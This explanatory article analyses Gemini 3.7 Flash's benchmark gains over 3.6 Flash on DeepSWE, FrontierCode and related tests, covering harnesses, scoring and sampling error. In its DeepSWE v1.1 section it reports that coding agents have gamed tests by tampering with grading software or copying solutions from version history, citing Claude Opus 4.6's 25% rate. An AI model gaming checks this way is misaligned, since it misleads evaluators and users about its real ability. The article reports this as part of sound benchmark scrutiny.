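# Gemini 3.7 Flash benchmark gains over Gemini 3.6 Flash

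## The release and the scores Google announced

Gemini 3.7 Flash is a large language model that Google released on 13 August 2026, 23 days after its predecessor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. It takes in text, images, audio and video and writes text, and Google aimed it mainly at programming and at office work that runs over many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. In the text of Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the company picked out five of them, and the new model scored higher than the old one on every one:

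| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Production-ready code | 34.4% | 43.6% | 9.2 points | 27% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 49.0% | 65.3% | 16.3 points | 33% |
| WebDev Arena | Web development | 1538 | 1588 | 50 Elo points | not meaningful |
| GDP.pdf | Understanding complex documents | 22.0% | 34.0% | 12.0 points | 55% |
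| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 17.0% | 30.4% | 13.4 points | 79% |

A longer table appears in the model card, the document a developer publishes with a model to set out its specifications, scores and safety results. The card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), has 20 rows of scores. The new model leads on 18 of them and trails by 0.7 points on the other two, both from CharXiv, a test of reading charts. So the five announced pairs lean towards the larger gains. On LVBench, a test of understanding long videos, the rise was only 1.2 points. (Size can't have been the only criterion, though: the announcement's text also passes over a 14.1-point rise on OSWorld-2.0, a test of operating a computer.)

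The two documents differ slightly. The model card calls the web development test Code Arena, with the same ratings, and lists 3.6 Flash at 48.6% on DeepSWE, while the announcement lists 49.0%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the older model's card, gives a rounded 49%, so the 0.4-point difference, which matters little here, probably comes from rounding.

### How to read the scores

Tests like DeepSWE and AutomationBench use the model as an agent, working through a task in many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or business software. To fix a bug, an agent might open the relevant files, run the program's tests, read the error message, change a line and run the tests again. The model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, runs its commands, passes back the results and determines when the model stops. In the July card, Google DeepMind names Terminus-2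 as the harness for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a terminal.

A different harness can change a model's score, and so can the thinking level, Google's setting (low, medium or high) for how much a Gemini model reasons before it answers. Google's July card lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 71.6% on GDM-MRCR v2, a test of performance over long inputs. Its August card lists the same model at 81.5% at the same input length. Neither card explains the change, which may have nothing to do with the harness. The 9.9-point difference is larger than the gain Google announced on FrontierCode.

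Models' results also vary between attempts, so testers often let a model try each task more than once. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks and repeated runs. Suppose a model gets four tries at each of two tasks and solves one every time and the other once. Its pass@1 is the average of 100% and 25%, or 62.5%. Counting every task it solved at least once would give 100%, which is a poor guide for someone who plans to run the agent once and use the result.

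The ranking of the gains depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or relative to the starting score. AutomationBench rose from 17.0% to 30.4%, a gain of 13.4 percentage points, or 79% of its starting score. Low starting scores make relative gains look large, which is why AutomationBench has the largest relative gain in the table while DeepSWE has the largest gain in points. A third measure is how much the distance to 100% shrank. It shrank by about a third on DeepSWE, from 51.0 to 34.7 points, and by about a sixth on AutomationBench, from 83.0 to 69.6. DeepSWE is well ahead of the other three percentage tests on this measure, which may matter most to someone who has to clean up after a failed attempt.

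Every score also carries sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of tasks or runs. For tasks with a pass or fail result, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 40% on 100 tasks, the standard error is about 4.9 points, so a model with a true success rate of 40% would score between 30% and 50% on about 19 out of 20 such tests. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash for coding, AI agent projects* (2026) reports that FrontierCode 1.1 Main has 100 tasks. If each Gemini model had faced its own random draw of 100 pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 7 points, and luck alone could fairly easily produce a gap of 9.2 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models face the same tasks (a hard one tends to be hard for both) and repeated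 runs average out some of the noise. Google gives no margins of error in either model card, so readers can't tell how much smaller it is.

WebDev Arena works differently, since there is no answer key. It produces an Elo score, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, in which only the differences between scores have meaning. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected win rate against that model is

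1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model is expected to win 50% of comparisons against a model with an equal rating, and 91% against one rated 400 points lower. Gemini 3.7 Flash is rated 1588, 50 points above Gemini 3.6 Flash at 1538, so its web pages should win about 57% of comparisons between the two, a noticeable but modest preference. The 3% difference between the ratings doesn't mean the new model is 3% better, because adding 1,000 to every rating would change that percentage without changing any predicted win rate.

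### The Flash line from 3.5 to 3.8

Flash is Google's name for its Gemini models built for speed and low cost. Reporters describe the line differently. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* calls it the "workhorse version" of Gemini, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* uses "mid-tier", and SiliconANGLE uses "entry-level". Mid-tier seems the best fit, meaning a model priced below its maker's flagship and intended for everyday work at volume. Google has larger models, named Pro, and a cheaper one, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for high-volume agents and document processing. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) covered Flash-Lite's launch, which was on the same day as 3.6 Flash's.

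The Flash models mattered more in the summer of 2026 than their mid-tier position suggests. Axios reported on the day 3.7 Flash came out that Google had not delivered the Gemini 3.5 Pro it had promised. The Pro model available to developers was Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, and Flash was already far better at long programming tasks. In the July card, 3.1 Pro scored 12% on DeepSWE v1.1, compared with 37% for 3.5 Flash and 49% for 3.6 Flash.

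In its developer changelog, Google dates 3.5 Flash to 19 May 2026, 3.6 Flash to 21 July, 3.7 Flash to 13 August and 3.8 Flash to 2 September. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, contrasts that pace with the missing flagship model. On 8 October, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google deprecated it and began sending requests for it to 3.8 Flash, so outsiders can no longer rerun the August tests on 3.7 Flash through the Gemini API, the interface developers use to call the models.

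Google's current model of this class is Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released on 12 November 2026. In *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*, Rojas (2026) describes it as the workhorse tier below Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon and the replacement for 3.8 Flash. Rojas reports that Hydrogen scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, compared with 18.2% for 3.8 Flash, so the August scores describe a model that Google has since far surpassed.

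### How much of the gain came in the last step

At the launch of 3.7 Flash, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over the final say on major decisions at Google DeepMind a week earlier, posted figures for three months of progress on three benchmarks. 凤凰网's *Gemini 3.7 Flash正式发布，谷歌真的急了* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, gives the starting and end values, and Google's announcement supplies the values for 3.6 Flash in between:

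| Benchmark | 3.5 Flash (19 May) | 3.6 Flash (21 July) | 3.7 Flash (13 August) | Share of the rise in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 37.0% | 49.0% | 65.3% | 58% |
| Code Arena (Elo) | 1506 | 1538 | 1588 | 61% |
| AutomationBench | 13.4% | 17.0% | 30.4% | 79% |

Most of each rise since 3.5 Flash came between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash. The difference was largest on AutomationBench, where the score rose 3.6 points with 3.6 Flash and another 13.4 with 3.7 Flash. On Code Arena, 3.7 Flash is 82 Elo points above 3.5 Flash, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 62% against it.

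The first step took 63 days and the second took 23, but this doesn't establish that development sped up, because release dates don't show when the work happened. Google may have started on 3.7 Flash well before 3.6 Flash went on sale. Google DeepMind lists 3.6 Flash as the basis of 3.7 Flash. That fits a round of post-training (training applied after a model has learned from its main body of data) better than a new model built from scratch, and would make a short interval less surprising.

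The two model cards together allow the same comparison on some benchmarks outside Kavukcuoglu's three, and the pattern does not hold on all of them. Terminal-Bench 2.1 follows it, with scores of 76.2%, 78.0% and 85.8% for the three models in order of release. On GDM-MRCR v2, however, 3.6 Flash gained 14.5 points and 3.7 Flash added only 5.2. On CharXiv with tools, 3.6 Flash gained 4.5 points and 3.7 Flash lost 0.7. So the August release looks like a large improvement in coding and multi-step work with tools, while the July release did more for long inputs and charts.

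### The rivals in Google's table

Google DeepMind lists scores for its own two models and three competitors. All three competitors cost more per token than 3.7 Flash does at its introductory price. A token is the unit of text, about three-quarters of an English word, that companies use to measure and price the use of a model.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 is in the middle of the company's long-standing range, above the small Haiku models and below the larger Opus models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ranks above at least one other model in its family, since the July card lists GPT-5.6 Luna at exactly half the price that the August card lists for Terra. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 belongs to the larger of two Muse lines that SiliconANGLE mentions, since Meta made the smaller Muse Glimmer by training it on Muse Spark's output, a method called distillation.

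凤凰网 wrote that Flash could now rank alongside flagship models in some coding and web tests. "Flagship" is too generous for Sonnet 5, which sits below the Opus models, and SiliconANGLE's "comparable models" is more accurate. The comparison with Meta is less complete than the other two because Google's table has a Muse Spark score for only three of the five announced benchmarks (DeepSWE, Code Arena and GDP.pdf). It has none for FrontierCode or AutomationBench. The published AutomationBench scores come from a private set of tasks, which the benchmark's makers keep unpublished so that developers can't train models on them.

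## DeepSWE: long software engineering tasks

Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 16.3 points on DeepSWE, which measures whether an agent can make a sizeable change to an existing program without help. Datacurve, a startup that builds training data for coding models, released the test in late May 2026, when buyers had trouble telling the best coding models apart. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had similar scores on an older test, SWE-Bench Pro.

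SWE-Bench Pro draws on changes that programmers had already made to public projects, so the solutions may have been in a model's training data. For DeepSWE, Datacurve commissioned 113 new tasks for 91 open-source projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects. In *DeepSWE*, a conference talk for Datacurve, Shi (2026) said that the task writers are often maintainers or core contributors of the projects they write for. Entrpi's *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an independent guide to the tasks, lists 35 in TypeScript, 34 each in Go and Python, and 5 each in JavaScript and Rust.

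### What the agent has to do

Each task gives the agent a copy of a real project at a fixed point in its history and a written request. One request, which appears in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, is to extend ABS, a small programming language. ABS programs can already take part of a list by giving its start and end. The agent has to add a third number, the step, so that a program can take every second item, for example.

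EvalScope's *DeepSWE*, the documentation for a tool that runs benchmarks, includes a longer request of roughly 4,000 characters, almost twice the benchmark's average. It involves SuperJSON, a TypeScript library that converts a program's data to text and back. When a JavaScript program fails, it usually produces an error with a "stack", a list of the function calls that led to the failure. The agent has to add an option called `errorStack` that controls how SuperJSON saves and restores these stacks. Its settings include a maximum number of lines and a way to hide file paths, and programs that don't use the option must behave exactly as before. The request also specifies what one function should return if it receives text instead of a set of options.

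An attempt then goes like this:

1. The harness starts the agent in a sealed container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. The agent has no internet access and 90 minutes to finish.
2. The agent explores the project, writes code, runs any tests it likes and commits its changes, which means recording them in the project's version history.
3. The grading software copies those changes into a fresh container.
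4. It runs the project's existing tests, to check that nothing has broken, and then the new tests for the task, which the agent never sees.
5. The attempt passes only if the code passes both sets of tests.

Each task's author writes a reference solution that the agent never sees, and these solutions add a median of 612 lines. The median task has 38 hidden tests, by Entrpi's count, and the largest has 192. People wrote these tests by hand to check what the program does, so in principle any working solution passes, however the agent built it. Some requests leave less freedom, though. The SuperJSON request names a function and its exact output, and Shi acknowledged that prompts still sometimes hint at a method.

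All models on Datacurve's leaderboard use the same harness, mini-swe-agent, and attempt the full set of tasks four times at each reasoning setting. The score is pass@1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, notes that running out of time or exceeding the model's input limit counts as a failure, while faults in the provider's service don't count at all.

A shared harness keeps differences between companies' own tools out of the comparison, but it could still suit some models better than others. Datacurve's evidence against this is a trial on ten SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with one run for each combination of model and harness. That's too little data to rule out a difference of several points, so someone who uses Gemini through Google's own coding tools may see a different gain.

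### An outside audit and version 1.1

Within a week of the launch, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran Datacurve's reference solutions through Datacurve's own tests. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed that, the solutions for four tasks, from the projects LangChain, Narwhals, Prometheus and skrub, still failed, and they failed again when Kim ran each one alone. Kim did not identify the cause, which could have been a broken task, a flaky test (one that passes or fails at random) or a change in the surrounding software since Datacurve built the containers.

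Datacurve doesn't seem to have answered Kim directly, but it revised the benchmark in June. Its post announcing the revision, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), covers two of Kim's three possible causes. Datacurve corrected for changes in the software that some tasks depend on and removed flaky tests. It kept all 113 tasks, and Datacurve's *DeepSWE* still lists the Narwhals task that Kim flagged. It isn't clear whether all four reference solutions now pass.

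A Hacker News reader found another suspicious task, for the text editor Quill, soon after the launch. Every model had failed all four attempts at it, apparently because the container couldn't connect to the Chromium browser. That task is still in the list too.

These faults affect the scores themselves more than the comparison between the two Gemini models. A task that nobody can pass lowers the highest possible score by 0.9 points without favouring the newer model. Even if all four of Kim's tasks had been scored as passes for 3.7 Flash and failures for 3.6 Flash, they would explain only 3.5 points of the 16.3-point difference between the models.

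Version 1.1 also made cheating harder. The new fresh container in step 3 stops an agent from passing by tampering with the testing software. Datacurve also removed later entries from each project's version history, where an agent might have found a finished solution to copy. Shi reported that Claude Opus 4.6 looked for solutions this way in 25% of the attempts Datacurve examined, compared with about 1% for Gemini models. Those attempts included some at SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve searched the projects in June and found no existing solutions to its tasks, so no earlier scores had benefited from copying.

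Of the ten model configurations that Datacurve ran on both versions, eight moved by less than 4 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the most, rising from 28% to 37% at the same thinking level. Because the model was the same, the 9-point rise must have come from the revised test, perhaps with some random variation between runs. That rise is more than half the gain Google announced for 3.7 Flash, which is a good reason never to compare a v1.0 score with a v1.1 score.

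### The scores and the settings behind them

All five scores in Google's table are from v1.1. The last two columns compare each model with 3.7 Flash, and the standard errors assume a single run of each model on its own random draw of tasks:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Gap to 3.7 Flash | Gap in tasks | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.6% | +4.3 points | 5 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.3% | | | |
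| Muse Spark 1.2 | 54.9% | −10.4 points | 12 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.8% | −11.5 points | 13 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.0% | −16.3 points | 18 | 2.5 |

Google DeepMind doesn't say in the model card who ran DeepSWE on the Gemini models or at which thinking level, and refers readers to a separate methodology page. On Datacurve's leaderboard of 14 June, Gemini 3.5 Flash has 37% at medium thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 12% at high. Google used the same two figures in its July card, so it probably took at least its older scores from Datacurve. Shi also said that Datacurve helps AI companies track their models on the benchmark.

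A single run over 113 tasks can't produce 65.3%, because 73 passes make 64.6% and 74 make 65.5%. If every attempt counted, 65.3% requires at least four full runs, with 295 passes in 452 attempts. Sonnet 5's 53.8% also requires at least four. Four runs would fit Datacurve's procedure, though Google could have followed the same procedure.

The thinking level is the more important unknown. On the June leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 54% at medium effort and 67% at its highest setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 49% to 59%. A change of setting can therefore move a score almost as much as the step from 3.6 to 3.7 Flash did. Nothing suggests that Google tested its two models at different levels, but a reader who wants to attribute the whole gain to the new model has to assume that it didn't. (Google's developer guide gives different DeepSWE figures again.)

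A score of 65.3% was high for a mid-tier model. It would have ranked third on the same leaderboard in June, behind Claude Fable 5 at 70% and GPT-5.5 at 67%, and ahead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's mid-tier model also improved quickly, rising about 24 points from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had 30% in June, to Sonnet 5.

### Sampling error

How likely is it that 3.7 Flash was simply lucky? The simplest calculation treats each score as a single run on 113 independent tasks. The formula from the previous section then gives a standard error of 4.5 points for 3.7 Flash and 4.7 for 3.6 Flash. For the difference between two independent scores, the squares of the standard errors add up:

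√(4.5² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.5 points

The 16.3-point gain over 3.6 Flash is 2.5 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction only about once in 80 comparisons. The 4.3-point gap to GPT-5.6 Terra is well within one standard error, so DeepSWE doesn't establish that Terra is better than 3.7 Flash. The leads over Sonnet 5 and Muse Spark 1.2 are probably real, but each is a little short of the two standard errors that researchers usually require.

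This calculation combines the error from chance in single attempts with the error from Datacurve's choice of tasks. Repeated runs reduce only the first. Averaging four runs halves that part of the error, to at most 3.3 points for the difference between the two Gemini models, or about a fifth of the gain. So if both models had four runs at comparable settings, 3.7 Flash is almost certainly better on these 113 tasks. It is less certain that it would gain as much on a different set of 113 tasks.

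Datacurve's leaderboard lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at 37% ±2%, which looks very precise for a test with 113 tasks. Epoch AI describes the margin as a run-to-run interval, so it covers variation between repeated attempts but not variation from the choice of tasks.

Both Gemini models faced the same tasks, which allows a better comparison than the one above. Tasks that both models solve, or that both fail, say nothing about which is better. Only the tasks on which they differ matter. Suppose each model makes one attempt at each of *n* tasks, the new model alone solves *b* of them and the old model alone solves *c*. The gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

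√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose, hypothetically, that 3.7 Flash solved 24 tasks that 3.6 Flash failed, and failed 6 that 3.6 Flash solved. The net gain would be 18 tasks, or about 3.5 standard errors, because the standard error would be 4.6 points instead of 6.5. The more often the two models solve and fail the same tasks, the smaller *b* + *c* becomes and the more certain the gain.

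Models seem to agree fairly well on which tasks are difficult. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* accompanies a release of 36,289 results from 68 subjects (models or versions of them). The lab fitted a simple statistical model that predicts each result from one number for the subject's ability and one for the task's difficulty, with an adjustment for test conditions. Given a random pass and a random failure from results not used for fitting, the statistical model gave the pass a higher chance of success 84.5% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from differences in ability between subjects, but 84.5% would be hard to reach if each model found different tasks difficult. The lab's overview doesn't name the subjects, so it's unclear whether they include the two Gemini models, and the actual values of *b* and *c* remain unknown. Still, 2.5 standard errors is probably an underestimate.

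### What kind of improvement the score reflects

Entrpi classifies 106 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as feature requests, 4 as bug fixes and 3 as enhancements to existing features. In its announcement, Google credits 3.7 Flash with strong gains in "debugging and issue resolution" shortly before giving the DeepSWE scores, but four bug fixes are far too few to support that claim. Shi listed finding bugs and reorganising existing code among the kinds of work DeepSWE underrepresents.

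Because the scoring is all-or-nothing, a model that gets slightly more of the details right can score much higher. Suppose a task has 38 hidden tests and the agent's code passes each one independently with probability *q*. The chance of passing the whole task is *q*³⁸, which is 46% if *q* is 98% and 68% if *q* is 99%. Real tests aren't independent, since one mistake often fails several at once, so these numbers are only an illustration. Still, 3.7 Flash could have made its 16-point gain on DeepSWE this way, without being able to do kinds of work that 3.6 Flash couldn't.

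Shi's observations of other models are consistent with this. In about two-thirds of the Claude attempts that Datacurve examined, the agent left out part of a multi-part request, such as support for one of two ways to call a function. The older Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro wrote tests for their own code much less often than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 did, so they had fewer chances to catch mistakes before finishing. Google says 3.7 Flash puts more effort into planning and using tools. If that includes checking its own work, it could account for a good part of the gain, but Google hasn't published a breakdown of how the model's attempts failed.

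The gain is unlikely to come from memorised answers, because Google gives 3.7 Flash a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, two months before the tasks became public. Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. Datacurve's main business is training data, and any AI company can buy or write long feature requests with hidden tests and train on them. This might raise DeepSWE scores more than everyday performance. The smaller gains of 3.7 Flash on FrontierCode (9.2 points) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (7.8 points) would fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if the three tests measure different skills.

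By October the best models were scoring well above the August results. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which collects published results for 32 models, ranks Meta's Muse Wonder Full first, at 79.0% on its maximum setting. Meta reported that score itself, and the listing doesn't record the harness, so it may not be strictly comparable. As reported, the score is 13.7 points above 3.7 Flash's, a gap almost as large as 3.7 Flash's lead over 3.6 Flash.

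## FrontierCode: code that a maintainer would accept

DeepSWE passes any change that works. But maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project's official code, may reject a working change because it edits unrelated files or doesn't follow the conventions of the existing code. FrontierCode tests for both problems, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 9.2 points higher on it than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

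Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode on 8 June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, where models with high scores on older benchmarks often wrote patches (proposed code changes) that human maintainers wouldn't accept. Cognition therefore recruited more than 20 maintainers to build 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and they spent over 40 hours on each task.

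In Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task gives the agent a copy of a project and one real issue to resolve on its own. The request is about a third as long as a typical one in SWE-Bench Pro and comes with the project's general rules on testing, formatting and style. The agent has to infer the rest of what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would. The finished patches are smaller than DeepSWE's, so the difficulty comes mostly from the standard the code has to meet.

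The tasks form three nested sets. Extended has all 150, Main has the hardest 100 and Diamond has the hardest 50. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, scored 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. If the same reasoning setting was best on all three, it scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. Google's figures are for Main, which leaves out the easiest third, so they're a poor guide to how the models handle routine requests.

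### One task, from request to score

Lu and colleagues take their example from jsonschema, a C++ project. The program prints warnings from many places in its code, and the maintainer wants them all to go through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. It must add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems.

The grading software runs hidden tests, as on DeepSWE, and checks that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passed before the change can't show that the change did anything. It limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may add. A language model checks the patch's readability and style against criteria the maintainer wrote. Since two good solutions may use different names or error messages, a language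 model can also adapt the tests to fit the agent's code before they run.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker, which would stop a patch from being merged into the official code, or as a non-blocker, which affects only the quality score. One blocker in the jsonschema task concerns multi-line warnings. Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through `LOG_WARNING()` and printed the remaining lines directly to standard error. Users would see the same text either way, but if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. An attempt with this flaw scores zero, even if the rest is good.

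An attempt that clears every blocker earns the combined weight of all the criteria it meets. Suppose the blockers in a task carry 60% of the weight, readability carries 20%, and type safety and naming carry 10% each. (These weights are invented.) Five runs might go like this:

| Run | Blockers | Other criteria missed | Score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All met | None | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | All met | Readability | 80% | Yes |
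| 3 | All met | Naming | 90% | Yes |
| 4 | One failed | None | 0% | No |
| 5 | One failed | Type safety | 0% | No |

Three of the five runs cleared the blockers, so the pass rate is 60%, but the score is 54%. Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning setting, averages the results over runs and tasks, and reports the setting with the highest average.

### Why 43.6% is not a merge rate

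Google DeepMind labels its FrontierCode row "Score", so 43.6% is the average with partial credit. The pass rate can't be lower than the score and is usually a little higher. People often confuse the two. For example, Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) takes Opus 4.8's score of 13.4% on Diamond to mean that maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of its patches. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, gives the corresponding pass rate as 14.5%.

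Digital Applied gives two more pairs of scores and pass rates for Diamond, 29.3% and 30.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.7% and 6.4% for GPT-5.5. A Cognition post that traeai (2026) reproduces gives Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% on Extended. Dividing each score by its pass rate gives the average mark of a passing attempt, which is between 89% and 97% in all four cases. If 3.7 Flash's passing attempts were about as good, its pass rate on Main was between 45% and 49%. This estimate is rough because all four pairs come from the first version of the benchmark and none from Main.

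Even the pass rate only approximates the share of patches that would be merged, because no maintainer reviews the patches. Tests and a language model grade them against criteria that a maintainer wrote in advance, and a person reading the code might be more forgiving or spot a problem that the criteria missed.

### What changed in version 1.1

Google's scores are from version 1.1, which dropped Diamond from the reported results. Under a rule introduced in that version, agents may look things up online, but a run scores zero if Cognition flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution.

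The revision also changed the order of some models. In *Claude Sonnet 5 is now available in Devin* (2026), Cognition put Sonnet 5 ahead of Opus 4.8 and warned that coming adjustments might shift the rankings slightly. Opus 4.8 then moved ahead on Extended, rising from 51.8% to 59.6% while Sonnet 5 rose from 53.8% to 56.2%, according to Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*. A rule that only takes points away can't explain why both scores rose, so either Cognition also changed something else or it had previously been stricter about internet use.

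This makes comparisons across versions misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash's 34.4% on Main is close to the 34.3% that Opus 4.8 scored in June, but Opus 4.8 would probably score well above 34.3% on the new Main, since the revision alone raised its Extended score by 7.8 points.

### The gain and the lead

Google lists four models on FrontierCode 1.1 Main:

| Model | Score | Gap to 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
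| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.6% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.7% | −0.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.3% | −2.3 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.4% | −9.2 points |

Each score averages 500 attempts, five at each of 100 tasks. The 9.2-point gain over 3.6 Flash is equivalent to full marks on 46 more attempts, and the 0.9-point lead over Sonnet 5 is equivalent to full marks on four or five more. Chance variation between runs gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of at most 3.2 points. The gain over 3.6 Flash is nearly three times that, so 3.7 Flash is very probably better on these tasks, if Cognition tested both models in the same way. The lead over Sonnet 5 and the 2.3-point lead over Terra are both smaller than 3.2 points and could easily be luck.

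More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but not enough to settle the order of 3.7 Flash and Sonnet 5. In a Hacker News thread, a member of the FrontierCode team, whom techstackups identifies as swyx, guessed that reasonable confidence intervals would take 50 or more runs. Fifty runs would cut the maximum standard error to about 1 point, which is still more than the lead. Cognition doesn't emphasize the lead either. Its *Gemini 3.7 Flash is now available in Devin* (2026), which uses the Extended set, credits the model with "Claude Sonnet 5-level performance".

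### Models or pairs of model and tool

On FrontierCode, Cognition generally runs each model in its maker's own coding tool, whereas DeepSWE uses the same harness for every model. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, which draws on Cognition's data file, lists Claude models with Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT models with OpenAI's Codex and Grok models with Grok Build. Sonnet 5 and Terra aren't listed, but they very likely ran in Claude Code and Codex respectively.

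The Gemini models are an exception. Cognition ran 3.6 Flash at medium thinking in a harness labelled "chisel", apparently an earlier name for its command-line tool, Devin CLI. LLM Reference lists no harness, thinking level or evaluator for 3.7 Flash. Cognition probably ran that model too, since the tasks are private and it published its own results for 3.7 Flash the day the model was released, but Google could have done it, because Cognition offers the evaluation to model developers. Gemini 3.8 Flash also ran in chisel at medium, so 3.7 Flash most likely did too.

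If so, the 9.2-point gain compares two models in the same harness, while the comparison with Sonnet 5 and Terra also reflects the tools they ran in. That second comparison may be more useful to someone choosing between Claude Code and Gemini in Devin, but it doesn't show which model writes better code. The harness might explain some of the differences from DeepSWE, where Terra scored higher than 3.7 Flash and Sonnet 5 much lower, but those differences could equally come from what the two benchmarks reward.

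3.8 Flash scored 41.2%, 2.4 points less than 3.7 Flash, the model it replaced. That is a reason to be a little cautious about 3.7 Flash's 9.2-point gain. 3.8 Flash may have been slightly worse at this kind of work, or 3.7 Flash may have had a lucky set of runs or a more favourable setup. The gain from 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash is 6.8 points, so "about 7 to 9 points" is a safer summary of the improvement than 9.2.

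Both 3.6 and 3.8 Flash scored best at medium among the published reasoning settings. This is surprising because more reasoning usually helps on programming tests. One possible explanation is that an agent that thinks longer also changes more code, and FrontierCode penalises changes that nobody asked for.

### Can anyone measure a maintainer's taste?

The main objection to FrontierCode is that its criteria are subjective and its tasks are private, so outsiders have to trust Cognition's judgement. On the jsonschema task, for example, another maintainer might have merged Opus 4.8's patch and tidied up the warnings later. If the criterion it failed had been a non-blocker, the same attempt could have scored 90% or more instead of zero.

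On Hacker News, swyx said there are 3,000 grading criteria, or about 20 per task, and estimated that a language model judges roughly 60% of them. A language model judge might give some models higher scores because of their style.

Cognition uses several checks to control the quality of FrontierCode's tasks. Each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see if the criteria wrongly reject it. The author must also write four solutions of different quality, whose scores should be spread between 0 and 100%. A Cognition researcher reviews every task, and researchers solve a random subset themselves.

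Lu and colleagues also report 81% fewer false positives (bad patches that the grading accepts) than on SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere in the post, they say the 81% covers all grading errors, including good patches that are rejected, and compare FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks". The difference matters because a benchmark can reduce false positives just by being strict. FrontierCode has so many ways to score zero that its greater risk is rejecting good work. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) calls the 81% figure the real selling point if it holds up, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the tasks.

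Cognition also has commercial interests. Its own model, SWE-2, is on the leaderboard, and the company was selling 3.7 Flash at a discount when it praised the model's small, tidy patches on narrowly defined rewrites of existing code. None of this gives it an obvious reason to favour 3.7 Flash over 3.6 Flash. Both models faced the same criteria, so these objections apply less to the gain than to the 43.6% score.

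### Later scores and version 2.0

In early October, the highest score LLM Reference listed on FrontierCode 1.1 Main was 54.6%, for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 points above 3.7 Flash. Anthropic's mid-tier model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 52.1%, 9.4 points above Sonnet 5. Google's mid-tier model improved by about as much in August.

Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to FrontierCode 2.0, where scores are much lower. Gemini 4 Argon scored 60.5% on version 1.1 and 26.3% on 2.0. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best 2.0 score Cognition has announced for a Gemini model, at 40.0%. That score can't be compared with 3.7 Flash's 43.6%, which comes from a different test.

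## Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro: gains that depend on the test and the setup

Google has published several scores for the two Gemini models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 3.6 to 12.8 points over 3.6 Flash, depending on which scores are compared. On SWE-Bench Pro, an older programming test, it gained only 1.7 points.

### What Terminal-Bench asks for

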